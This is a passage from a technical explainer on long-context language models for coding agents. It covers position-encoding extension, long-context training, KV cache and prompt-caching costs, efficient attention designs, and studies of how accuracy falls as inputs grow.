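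*η* · (error on short texts, original encoding) + (1 − *η*) · (error on long texts, rescaled encoding)

with *η* setting the balance. With this mixed training, LLaMA3-8B reached 128,000 tokens and kept more than 98.5% of its short-task performance.

Switching helps a programmer who asks for one function in a short prompt, but it protects a coding agent less. The agent in the earlier example starts with 15,000 tokens of instructions, so a model that switches at 8,000 tokens would use its long-input encoding from the first step. Any crowding of nearby positions would then affect every line the agent writes, including small local edits.

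### Why long distances are rare in training

Training includes relatively few examples of tokens that are far apart, even within the window a model was trained on. A sequence of *L* tokens contains *L* − *i* pairs of tokens at distance *i*. In a 4,096-token sequence, distance 1 occurs 4,095 times and distance 4,095 occurs once. If every training text filled the window, distances beyond half the window would make up a quarter of all pairs, and distances beyond three quarters only about 6%.

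Real texts are often shorter than the window. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted the distances between tokens in SlimPajama, a public training collection, for *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* They used pieces of up to 2,048 tokens. Distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20% of the total, and those of 1,536 or more less than 5%. Both shares would be only slightly higher if every window were full. Most of the imbalance at this length therefore arises because a window contains fewer distant pairs of tokens than close ones, and it would remain with longer documents.

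Document length matters far more for windows of 128,000 tokens. A 3,000-token source file has no examples of links between tokens more than 3,000 apart. Files in the repositories that Rando and colleagues collected averaged about that length or less, so a model can't learn much about distant links from individual code files.

To test whether a distance's rarity in training affects performance, An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on 2,000-token sequences and one on 4,000-token sequences. They hid four six-digit numbers in longer and longer inputs until the model found fewer than two. The model trained on longer sequences could handle 1,400-token inputs after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But both reached 1,280 tokens when that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. The number of examples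 at a given distance therefore seems to matter more than the nominal window. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) expresses this point mathematically as a bound on how much training can change attention to a position. The bound shrinks as that position becomes rarer.

An and colleagues also found a way to improve models without further training. When the model runs, their method replaces the largest distances between tokens with smaller ones that were common in training, and keeps the true distances for nearby tokens. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B gained more than ten points on long-input tests. The models had evidently learned skills that they failed to apply at distances that were rare in training. At the time, most open models handled less than half their training length effectively.

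### Long-context training in recent models

Rescaling alone can keep perplexity low on long inputs without enabling the model to use distant text. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) tested a model scaled with YaRN, without further training, on inputs up to twice its original window. Perplexity stayed steady, but the model did not use information beyond the old range, much like a model given only a cropped input. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) also reports low perplexity with lost recall when the RoPE base is too small. Most tokens are predictable from the text just before them, so a model can score well on perplexity and still miss a distant definition that a function needs.

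Code Llama also had trouble retrieving information from long prompts, even though its perplexity on large source files kept improving up to 100,000 tokens, far beyond the 16,384 used in training. When Rozière and colleagues placed a small function somewhere in a long prompt and asked for the function's return value, the model's recall declined past 16,000 tokens.

Developers therefore add a training stage on long text. In an early example, InternLM2's context window grew from 4,000 tokens to 32,000, the same eightfold stretch as above, in a stage that took about 9% of its training steps (*InternLM2 Technical Report*, 2024). Half the data in that stage was still shorter than 4,096 tokens. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that training on long sequences also makes attention less diffuse, and linked diffuse attention to recall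 errors.

Reports from 2026 give a better idea of how much training is enough. Kojic and colleagues tracked Mellum 2 on RULER, a set of artificial tests that includes finding and combining facts in long inputs. After about 30 billion tokens of long-context training, or about 0.3% of the amount used in its original training, the model's scores at every length were within roughly one percentage point of their final values. They continued to 117 billion tokens mainly so that the part of the model that routes tokens to specialised subnetworks could settle.

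The choice of data mattered less than expected. Adding a long-document mixture that had helped another open model lowered RULER scores by two to three points. For code, the training examples combined related files from one repository, and the model was trained to fill in a missing piece of the last file. This places definitions and their uses as far apart as they are in real projects, which single files can't do.

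*EngGPT2* (2026) compares versions of another open model from before and after a long-context training stage, both extended with YaRN to at least 64,000 tokens. The earlier version's accuracy fell sharply as inputs grew, while the later one kept much more of its accuracy, though its results were still modest. Gentler scaling may explain some of the difference, because the later version's context window was extended only twofold and the earlier version's sixteenfold.

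Training at a medium context length can improve a model's performance at a longer one. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), researchers varied the amount of training at 32,000 tokens, then gave each version the same short stage at 128,000. With twelve times as much medium-length training, one model's score rose from 5 to 20 out of 100 on a recall test with many competing keys, and from 23 to 37.5 on a test with several queries at once. Scores on the simplest test, finding a single item in plain filler, were perfect at every stage, so a developer who checked only that test would have stopped the medium-length training too early.

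Some developers now combine extension with training on agent work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a model whose context window grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens during 100 billion tokens of such training. On the RULER benchmark, it came within about five points of a conventionally extended version at lengths up to 128,000 tokens but trailed by 14 at 256,000. After a separate long-context training stage was added, it beat the conventional version at every length from 64,000 tokens up and stayed within two points of it on shorter inputs.

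### Which losses training removes

Further training removes most of the failure at new distances between tokens. Ding and colleagues extended the context window of Llama 2 7B to 64,000 tokens and measured the model's perplexity on mathematical texts. Before further training, perplexity was 72.5 with position interpolation, 4.2 with YaRN and 3.2 with scaling factors that they found by search. Afterward, it was between 2.36 and 2.44 with all three methods.

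Recall differs more clearly between the methods, even after training. At 64,000 tokens, Mellum 2 scored 0.64 out of 1 on RULER with YaRN in selected layers, 0.52 with a larger base in every layer, and 0.33 with its original encoding. Each score comes from the best point in that version's long-context training, so a poor choice of encoding can limit a model even after it has trained on plenty of long text. The comparison is imperfect because the weaker versions trained on sequences of at most 64,000 tokens, and a formatting fault lowered some of the RULER scores throughout.

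Losses on short tasks have at least two causes. One is the change to the position encoding. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adjusts rotation speeds and attention scaling separately for different parts of the model without changing its weights. Short-task scores still fell, though by less than with YaRN, which applies one scaling rule throughout. Since the weights were the same, the loss can't be due to forgetting and must come from the altered angles and attention scores. Training the weights can compensate for some of this loss, but the short training runs by Chen and Peng and their colleagues didn't eliminate it.

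The other cause is the extra training. LongRoPE2 restores the original encoding for short inputs, so any remaining loss on them must come from changes to the weights. That loss was under 1.5% for LLaMA3-8B after 10 billion tokens. Including short texts in the long-context stage, as InternLM2's developers did, should help limit this loss. Meta used 800 billion tokens to extend the same family in Llama 3.1. Shang and colleagues found that their LongRoPE2 version kept comparable accuracy on short tasks with one eightieth of that training.

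Code Llama remains the clearest before-and-after test on programming, and its losses were small, but its models date from 2023 and trained on sequences of only 16,384 tokens. JetBrains has released the Mellum 2 base model from both before and after its extension, so anyone can repeat the comparison at 131,072 tokens. However, Mellum 2's extension stage also included examples of agents working on code, which could raise the later model's scores and hide a loss caused by the encoding.

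## What long inputs cost, and cheaper forms of attention

A model trained for a million-token window still needs enough computing power and memory to process an input that long. Under full attention, where each token attends to every token before it, the computation grows much faster than the input. Companies reduce this computation by reusing earlier results, which should leave the generated code unchanged. They also build models that skip part of the input, but these may miss something the code needs.

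### Comparing every token with every earlier one

Each token in an input can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so an input of *N* tokens needs *N*(*N* + 1)/2 comparisons between a query and a key, or roughly *N*²/2. That is about 512 million comparisons for 32,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. An input about 31 times longer therefore needs about 980 times as many comparisons.

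Each comparison takes about 2*d* operations, where *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and adding the weighted value takes another 2*d*. A layer does this in several parallel units called heads, each with its own queries. With *H* heads, one layer needs

4*d* · *H* · *N*²/2 = 2*HdN*² operations

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for a test model built at the Chinese company MiniMax. The model has 41 layers with 64 heads each, and *d* is 128. It uses about 6 billion of its 109 billion parameters for each token. Outside attention, a model needs roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so that arithmetic grows only in proportion to the input length. By this estimate, attention takes about 1.8 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the model at 32,000 tokens and 56 times as much at a million. Below about 18,000 tokens, attention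 takes less arithmetic than the rest, so a large window adds little computation to a short request.

The quadratic total applies to reading the input, a stage engineers call prefill. Once the model starts writing, it compares each new token once with each earlier token, so the work per token grows only in proportion to the length. But the hardware also has to fetch the stored keys and values from memory for each new token, and at long lengths this can take more time than the arithmetic.

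### The size of the KV cache

Those stored keys and values make up the KV cache, and its size follows from the model's design:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Lai and colleagues' model has four key-value heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, its cache takes up about 84 KB per token, or 84 GB for a million tokens. They ran their speed tests on the Nvidia H800, which has 80 GB of memory, so one user's million-token cache would not fit on the chip even without the model itself. An 80-layer model with eight key-value heads of the same size needs about 330 KB per token, or 330 GB for a million.

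Developers have found ways to reduce every factor in this formula except the head size. In Lai and colleagues' model, 16 query heads share each key-value head, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. If each of the 64 query heads had its own keys and values, the cache for a million tokens would take 1.3 terabytes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from another Chinese company, describes a model that shares keys and values across layers and stores most of them in four bits instead of the usual sixteen. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging each group of neighbouring tokens into one cache entry. Using fewer bits and merging tokens discard detail, so in principle they could make an exact variable name or constant harder to recover.

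### What an agent session costs

A coding agent incurs these costs repeatedly because the harness sends the whole history with every request. If an agent makes 20 requests, starting at 10,000 input tokens and growing by 10,000 each time, the last request contains 200,000 input tokens, but all 20 together contain 2.1 million.

Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated work. The company running the model keeps the KV cache between requests, so the model processes only the new tokens. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that point, so the cached ones are the same as those the model would recompute. Caching therefore shouldn't make the generated code less reliable.

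The table shows the cost of the example session in dollars, excluding the model's output. The prices per million tokens come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, from OpenAI, and from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, and were current at the start of December 2026.

| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Session without caching | Session with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
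| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 16.80 | 2.38 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 | 16.80 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.00 | none listed | 0.20 | 8.40 | 1.18 |

With caching, the provider charges the write price once for each of the 200,000 tokens and the read price for the other 1.9 million. The Gemini figures use the ordinary input price for new tokens. Caching cuts the bill to between a sixth and a seventh of the uncached amount. The rows aren't exactly comparable across companies, because each divides text into tokens differently.

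Caching matters even more in long sessions. If the same agent continues to 90 requests and a context of 900,000 tokens, its input adds up to about 41 million tokens. On Fable 5.2, that costs $328 without caching and $17 with it. Anthropic charged a tenth of the ordinary input price for cache reads in October 2025, and it charges a fortieth on Fable 5.2. At the older ratio, the session would cost $41 with caching.

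Anthropic's cheaper cache option expires after five minutes. If the programmer takes a longer break before the last of the 20 requests, the model has to process all 200,000 tokens again, and the session costs $4.24 instead of $2.38. A one-hour cache has a higher write price and would bring the session to $3.58, so it saves money if the programmer takes such a break and returns within the hour.

Changing earlier text also makes the cache unusable for everything after the change. If the harness deletes an old test log 20,000 tokens into a 200,000-token history, the model has to recompute nearly everything after it, which can cost up to $1.80 on Fable 5.2. Agent developers therefore have a financial reason to leave outdated material in the window, even if removing it would help the model.

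### Surcharges for long prompts

Until March 2026, Anthropic charged extra for requests over 200,000 tokens. *Anthropic Drops Long-Context Pricing* reports that these requests cost roughly twice the normal price for input and 1.5 times for output. In *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, Anthropic ended the surcharge for both models, so a 900,000-token request costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one. Willison (2026) wrote on 13 March that the change surprised him because OpenAI still charged more above 272,000 tokens for GPT-5.4, and Google above 200,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

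OpenAI kept its surcharge for GPT-6 Astra. If a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of every input token in it. Without caching, a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. In September 2026, OpenAI's price list still had separate columns for short and long context. By late November those columns were gone, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a single input price. An OpenAI help page still lists long context among the things that may add charges in some of its products.

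Google Cloud's price list also gives a single input price for Gemini 4 Argon, while the price for Gemini 3.1 Pro still doubles from $2 to $4 per million tokens once the input exceeds 200,000 tokens. A general footnote on the same page applies long-context rates to queries longer than 200,000 tokens, so it isn't entirely clear that Argon is exempt.

Anthropic still charges more for long prompts on its cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs five times as much on prompts over 100,000 tokens. Cached tokens count toward that threshold. The 20-request session would cost $0.83 on Haiku without caching, compared with $0.21 if the lower price applied throughout.

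The companies behind the leading models have mostly stopped charging extra per token for long prompts. They may now use forms of attention that need less computation, but competition could also explain the change. They publish little about how attention works in these models, so the evidence on more efficient attention comes mainly from open models, whose developers describe the designs in detail.

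### What each design skips

More efficient designs skip some of the comparisons that full attention makes. The table shows what happens when a model with a million tokens in its context generates one more. The 1,024-token attention window is from JetBrains' Mellum 2, and the sparse design is from Lai and colleagues.

| Form of attention | What the new token can attend to | Stored keys and values |
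|---|---|---|
| Full | All one million earlier tokens | Grow with every token |
| Sliding window | The latest 1,024 tokens | Stop growing at 1,024 tokens |
| Linear | A running summary of fixed size | None, only the summary |
| Sparse | About 2,000 tokens, chosen after a quick scoring of all of them | Grow with every token |

A hybrid model uses different forms of attention in different layers. In Mellum 2, one layer in four uses full attention, and the cache at 131,072 tokens is about a quarter the size it would be if every layer did. Computation in the full-attention layers still grows quadratically with input length, so a hybrid of this kind reduces attention computation at most fourfold, however long the input.

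### Functions outside a sliding window

With a 1,024-token window in every layer, a million-token input needs about one billion comparisons instead of 500 billion. Text from before the window can still influence the output indirectly. In the second layer, a token attends to neighbours that already carry information from their own neighbours in the first, so the reach grows by one window per layer. Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers and a 4,096-token window, has a theoretical reach of 131,072 tokens.

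Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, tested whether exact information survives this relay. They generated functions with random names that return random strings, hid them among unrelated Python functions, and had models complete a statement about the result. Here is a small example of their two-step task:

```python
def wqkfzp_447120():
    return mvzrta_093856()

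# ... unrelated functions ...

def mvzrta_093856():
    return "tqhbnwoxre"

assert wqkfzp_447120() ==
```

The names and strings are random, so the model can't answer from what it learned in training. In the simplest version, the first function returns the string itself. In an 8,000-token prompt, Mistral 7B and the code model StarCoder2-7B, which both use a 4,096-token sliding window, could do this only when the function was within about 4,000 tokens of the end of the prompt.

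Assogba and Ren then changed the size of Mistral's sliding window, keeping the model and prompts the same. With 2,048 tokens, the failures began closer to the end of the prompt, and with 8,192 tokens the score declined for distant functions but never fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the window caused the failures. General information about earlier code may pass from layer to layer, but a ten-letter string evidently does not. Both models use a sliding window in every layer, whereas hybrids such as Mellum 2 also have layers that can attend to the string directly.

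Models with full attention had trouble with a different feature of the code, forward references. Assogba and Ren use this term for a function calling one that the file defines later, as the first function does in the example above. Performance dropped in most conditions when the prompt contained forward references, by up to 44.9% for StarCoderBase-7B, 19.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 12.3% for GPT-4o.

Language models attend only to earlier tokens, which probably explains the drop. When the model processes the call to `mvzrta_093856`, it hasn't reached the definition, so the keys and values it stores for the call can't contain the string. It has to connect the call to the definition at the end of the prompt. Adding comments that state which functions depend on which improved scores on the multi-step tasks by up to three times.

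Many of the wrong answers would be hard to notice in a real program. About a fifth of the errors were strings from other functions that the researchers had added as distractors. When the correct answer joined the results of two functions, a third of the errors contained only one of the two results. The models are old and the longest prompts had 8,000 tokens, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The result for sliding windows should still hold for any layer that can't attend to tokens outside its window.

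### A running summary in place of the cache

Linear attention lets the model process any length of text without storing a key and a value for each token. In the usual formula, the weight of a token depends on exp(*q*·*k*), which mixes the query and the key, so the model has to compute it afresh for each pair. Linear attention replaces this with a product φ(*q*)·φ(*k*), where φ is a simple function applied to each list separately. The weighted sum of the values then becomes

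Σᵢ (φ(*q*)·φ(*kᵢ*)) *vᵢ* = φ(*q*) · Σᵢ φ(*kᵢ*)*vᵢ*

The sum on the right doesn't involve the query, so the model can store it as a table of numbers, add each new token's term to it, and reuse it for every later query. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the input.

The table in a linear-attention head stays the same size as the text grows. If each key and value is a list of 128 numbers, the table has 128 × 128 entries, or 16,384. An ordinary cache stores 256 numbers per token for each head, so it reaches that size after 64 tokens. A table this small can't hold every name and constant in a large codebase separately, and definitions added at different times may get mixed up, so developers usually combine linear layers with some full-attention layers.

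### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax released a hybrid of this kind, MiniMax-Text-01, and then returned to full attention for its coding and agent model M2. Haohai Sun, the company's head of pre-training, explained the decision in October 2025 in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun wrote that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but that larger versions turned out to have "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks". Such tasks combine several facts, much as a programmer might follow a tax rate from a settings file through two functions to an invoice.

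MiniMax's researchers designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But they didn't know whether those tests would predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Checking would have used a lot of the computing power that the hybrid was supposed to save.

MiniMax also tried a sliding-window hybrid. It took an existing full-attention model and trained it further with windows in some of its layers or heads. Performance fell noticeably as inputs grew, which Sun considered unacceptable for agents. MiniMax's analysis suggested that the original model had developed heads for finding distant information early in training, and that later training could hardly change them. The result is therefore mainly evidence against converting an already trained model to sliding windows. Sun pointed readers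 to Google's Gemma and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, which use sliding windows in some layers.

Other reasons for the return to full attention had little to do with accuracy. Software for linear attention was less mature, the method was more sensitive to rounding errors, and it still needed a good way to support prompt caching. In theory, linear attention starts to need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but Sun argued that a real service would need to solve these problems first.

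Sun published no scores, so readers can't tell how large the deficits were. Still, the admission is more credible because MiniMax had put a lot of work into linear attention and had good reason to want it to succeed. Some readers concluded that more efficient attention had no future. tscholak (2025), whose team builds hybrid models, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said this. Sun expected the benefits to emerge as inputs grew longer.

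MiniMax changed course again within a year. Its next model, M3, uses sparse attention and has a million-token window. MiniMax now calls quadratic growth an "inherent flaw" of full attention. Sun is one of Lai's co-authors on the paper about the new method.

### Choosing which tokens to read

Sparse attention keeps the individual keys and values but uses only some of them for each new token. Lai and colleagues' method divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small scoring unit uses its own short queries and keys to compare the current token with every earlier one, and gives each block the highest score among its tokens. The model then applies ordinary attention to 16 blocks (2,048 tokens), always including the block that contains the current token.

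A definition 800,000 tokens back can therefore still be available word for word, which isn't possible with a sliding window. If the scoring unit doesn't select the block that contains it, the rest of the layer can't use the definition at that step, but the error isn't permanent because the unit selects blocks again for the next token. Methods that save memory by deleting keys deemed unimportant are riskier for code, since a function that seemed irrelevant early in a session may matter later.

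The scoring step is still quadratic, because it scores every pair of tokens. It takes about one thirty-second of the arithmetic of full attention. This estimate assumes scoring lists of 128 numbers, a size that reproduces the saving Lai and colleagues report. At a million tokens, their method reduces attention arithmetic 28.4 times, and choosing the blocks accounts for almost nine tenths of what remains. On H800 chips, their implementation processed a million-token input 14.2 times faster than full attention and generated output 7.6 times faster. The method doesn't shrink the cache, because any block might be needed later.

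The scoring unit needs its own training because each block is either chosen or skipped, and ordinary training gets no gradient from that choice. Lai and colleagues trained the unit to imitate the main attention's weights. The model used full attention for the first 40 billion tokens while the scoring unit learned, because nearly random block choices had held back the whole model in early experiments.

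DeepSeek's designs combine selection with a smaller cache. DeepSeek-V4 merges each group of tokens into one entry and then selects among these entries. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, most layers have both this long-range attention and a sliding window, so nearby code stays available in full detail. The model also processes most input tokens with only part of its network. It uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

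### Matched tests of sparse attention

Lai and colleagues tested whether sparse attention lowers quality by training three versions of their 109-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention except during the warm-up, and one switched from full to sparse attention for the last 400 billion tokens. The first six rows below are scores out of 100. The last row is perplexity on material from SWE-bench, where lower is better.

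| Test | Full | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| EvalPlus | 59.4 | 61.8 | 60.0 |
| BigCodeBench | 44.8 | 44.0 | 45.7 |
| MBPP in several languages, pass@10 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench perplexity | 1.216 | 1.218 | 1.216 |

The code scores show no consistent loss. On HumanEval, one sparse version solved five more of the 164 problems than the full version, and another solved five fewer. But these tests are a poor measure of the effect of skipping distant code, because a typical HumanEval problem is a few hundred tokens long and the sparse model selects 2,048 tokens, enough to cover all of it.

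The RULER scores are more relevant, because at 32,000 tokens the model attends directly to only about 6% of the input for each new token. Lai and colleagues also trained the converted model on another 140 billion tokens of long-context data and tested it at 128,000 tokens, where the share is 1.6%. Its overall RULER score was 72.1, against 72.0 for full attention. It did slightly better at finding several hidden items (98.9 against 96.6) and slightly worse at following chains of variable assignments (96.8 against 97.8), the RULER task most like tracing a value through code. On HELMET, a broader set of long-input tests, it scored 45.9 against 46.5, and it was 2.1 points behind on the part that involves ranking and using retrieved documents. The paper lists closing the remaining gap in long-context recall as future work.

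These losses are small for such a large saving, and the matched training makes them better evidence than a comparison between different companies' models. But perplexity is a weak measure for agents, since it can stay low even when a model misses distant code. Resolve rates for the same three versions would be a more direct measure.

Finished models with sparse attention perform well as coding agents. MiniMax reports frontier-level results for M3 on long agent tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, which also uses sparse attention, beat Kimi K2 and GPT-5 when Ding and colleagues had agents write whole libraries. These results rule out a severe loss in performance from sparse attention, but comparing models from different companies can't reveal a small one.

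Small models seem to lose more accuracy than large ones when attention skips parts of the input. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a method that adds sparse attention to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models without retraining them. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed close to its full-attention scores on RULER up to a million tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model lost more when it had to find one item among many similar ones, especially at a million tokens. A codebase with dozens of similarly named functions would pose much the same problem.

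The method made processing long prompts 1.5 to 3 times faster, far less than the reduction in attention would suggest, because the rest of the model's computation was unchanged. It also compared well with switching to a smaller, full-attention model to gain speed. The sparse 4-billion-parameter model processed a 512,000-token prompt in about the same time as the full-attention 2-billion-parameter model, and scored higher on RULER at every length tested.

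## Why accuracy falls as the input grows

Even a model with full attention can lose accuracy as the input grows, including when the task stays the same and the added text is irrelevant. The model may fail to find the relevant text, confuse it with something similar, or find it and still get the answer wrong. Many tests of long inputs measure only recall, the ability to find and repeat text from the input, and a model can do well on them while its answers get much worse.

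### Correct recall, wrong answer

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, measured recall and problem solving on the same problems. They split each problem in two and put filler between the parts. For HumanEval, the prompt starts with a function's signature and description, continues with up to 30,000 tokens of filler, and ends with the instruction to write the function. They did the same with MMLU exam questions, GSM8K school maths problems, and an exercise in which the model receives the values of 50 variables and adds three of them. The essential information always comes in one piece at the beginning, where earlier research suggested models find it most easily.

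In a separate run, the model had to repeat the problem word for word, and any difference counted as a failure. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with a 128,000-token window. The filler text consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham.

| Task | Correct, no filler | Correct, 30,000 tokens | Recall, no filler | Recall, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
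| Adding three variables | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| MMLU | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 9.7% | 100.0% | 89.2% |

On MMLU, recall didn't change, while accuracy fell by 24 points. On HumanEval, recall fell by 10.8 points. Even if the model would otherwise have solved every problem it failed to repeat, poor recall would explain less than a quarter of the 47.6-point loss. Du and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B v0.3, a later version that no longer uses a sliding window. Its HumanEval score fell from 34.8% to zero, although its recall rose from 81.5% to 91.0%.

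Recall was therefore good, though not quite as perfect as the paper's title suggests. The prompt also made recall easy by telling the model to copy the problem description and giving it the heading to start under. A model that can copy the description when asked may still make little use of it when it goes straight to writing code.

One of the paper's examples shows a reasoning error after successful recall. In the problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 equals x2 + 46. The question of what x3 is comes after 25,000 spaces. The model restated the facts and worked out that x2 is 100, but then answered that x3 was impossible to determine because it didn't have the value of x2.

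### Blank filler and masked filler

Essays could distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the tests with whitespace. In one version, the whitespace separated the function's description from the instruction. In another, it came before both, which kept them next to each other. Finally, they put filler between them but masked it so that the model's attention skipped it. The table shows HumanEval scores with 30,000 tokens of each kind.

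| Filler | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Essays in between | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Whitespace in between | 25.6% | 23.8% |
| Whitespace before both parts | 39.0% | 25.0% |
| Masked tokens in between | 7.3% | 26.9% |

With masked filler, Llama solved 12 of the 164 problems instead of 94, a drop of 50 percentage points. The model attended to the same text as in the short prompt, and the only difference was the gap of 30,000 positions in the middle.

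The size of that loss is uncertain. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and Llama lost 22 points with 7,500 masked tokens but only 16.5 with 15,000. The paper also gives two figures for Llama's loss with whitespace in between, 31.7 points in the detailed results and 19.4 in the main text. Still, both models scored lower on all four tasks with 30,000 tokens of filler, whether the filler was essays, whitespace or masked tokens.

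### How attention thins out

One explanation for these losses is that attention weights sum to one, so every added token takes some weight from the others, even if its own score is low. Researchers call this attention dilution. *Context rot* (Lee, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of an "attention budget" that each new token depletes.

Suppose one relevant token has a score 10 higher than each of *n* irrelevant tokens. Its weight is then

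*e*¹⁰ / (*e*¹⁰ + *n*)

where *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000. The table compares this with a token whose lead is 14.

| Irrelevant tokens | Weight with a lead of 10 | Weight with a lead of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 42% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 55% |

At 1,000 tokens the two leads work almost equally well, but at a million the smaller one gives the relevant token hardly any weight. For the token to keep the same weight when the input becomes ten times longer, its lead has to grow by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

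These percentages describe a single attention head and don't translate directly into accuracy. A model has many heads in many layers, and irrelevant tokens don't all get the same score. Developers can also counteract dilution. For an eightfold extension of the context, YaRN multiplies all scores by 1.46, which would turn a lead of 10 into 14.6 and raise the weight at a million tokens from 2% to about 68%. Sparse attention limits dilution by dividing the weight among only the selected tokens. If a model selects 2,048 tokens, including the relevant one, a lead of 10 gives that token about 91% of the weight however long the input is.

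### Why dilution isn't the whole cause

A masked token has a weight of exactly zero, so it adds nothing to the denominator. With 1,000 ordinary tokens and 30,000 masked ones, a relevant token whose score leads by 10 would still get 96% of the weight. Dilution therefore can't explain why Llama and Mistral lost accuracy in the masked test.

The remaining possible cause is distance. Both models use rotary encoding, so skipping 30,000 positions changes the angles between the instruction and the function's description, which changes the attention scores. Du and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because long distances are rare in training, which An and colleagues found to be the cause of poor recall. An empty gap of 30,000 positions is also unlike any text a model has trained on, which might be why masked filler hurt Llama even more than whitespace did.

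The distance between the description and the instruction can't be the whole cause either. When the whitespace came before both, they were as close together as in the short prompt, yet Llama's score on HumanEval fell by 18.3 points and Mistral's by 9.8. The models could attend to the whitespace in that test, so it may have diluted their attention or distracted them.

Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone can reduce accuracy, even without distraction. Their tests support a narrower conclusion, because each test removes either dilution or distance but not both. Placing masked filler before the whole problem would remove both. With rotary position encoding, attention scores depend on the relative positions of tokens rather than their absolute positions, so in theory the model should then do almost exactly as well as with no filler.

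Shortening the input recovered most of Mistral's lost accuracy. Du and colleagues had the model copy a GSM8K problem out of a long prompt, then solve it in a new prompt that contained only the copy. When the long prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this method raised the score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the gain may come from working in two steps, since the method also raised the score without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, gained at most four points when it used a similar method to answer questions about collections of documents.

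### Smaller losses in larger models

Llama and Mistral have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and were already old when the paper appeared in October 2025. Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models, with whitespace between the two parts of each problem. These are the HumanEval scores:

| Model | No filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 65.2% |
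| Claude | 90.2% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 86.0% | 75.0% | 83.5% | 84.2% |

At 30,000 tokens, the models solved three to eight fewer of the 164 problems. The models had only one run at each length, so losses this small could be partly chance. Gemini lost 11 points at 7,500 tokens and recovered most of them at 15,000, which doesn't fit a steady decline with length.

The paper calls the Claude model Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in another. It also reports the same Claude scores for HumanEval and for adding three variables at every length. These scores almost certainly belong to HumanEval, because one of them, 90.2%, corresponds to 148 of its 164 problems, while the other models' scores for adding variables are all whole percentages. Claude's real scores for adding variables are therefore probably missing.

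Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A decline in reasoning alone should not push a model below chance, so refusals or answers in the wrong format may be responsible. Du and colleagues didn't test recall in the commercial models, which sometimes refused to repeat long inputs. The researchers also couldn't mask the filler in these models, because that requires control over the model's attention, so it is unclear whether the commercial models lost accuracy for the same reasons as the small ones.

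### Indirect questions and similar text

Real inputs contain text that resembles the answer, and a question may share few words with the passage that answers it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested the effects of both on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if customers put less text into the window, but others can check the results using its published code. Chroma extended the Qwen models' windows fourfold with YaRN, which may have further reduced their accuracy on long inputs.

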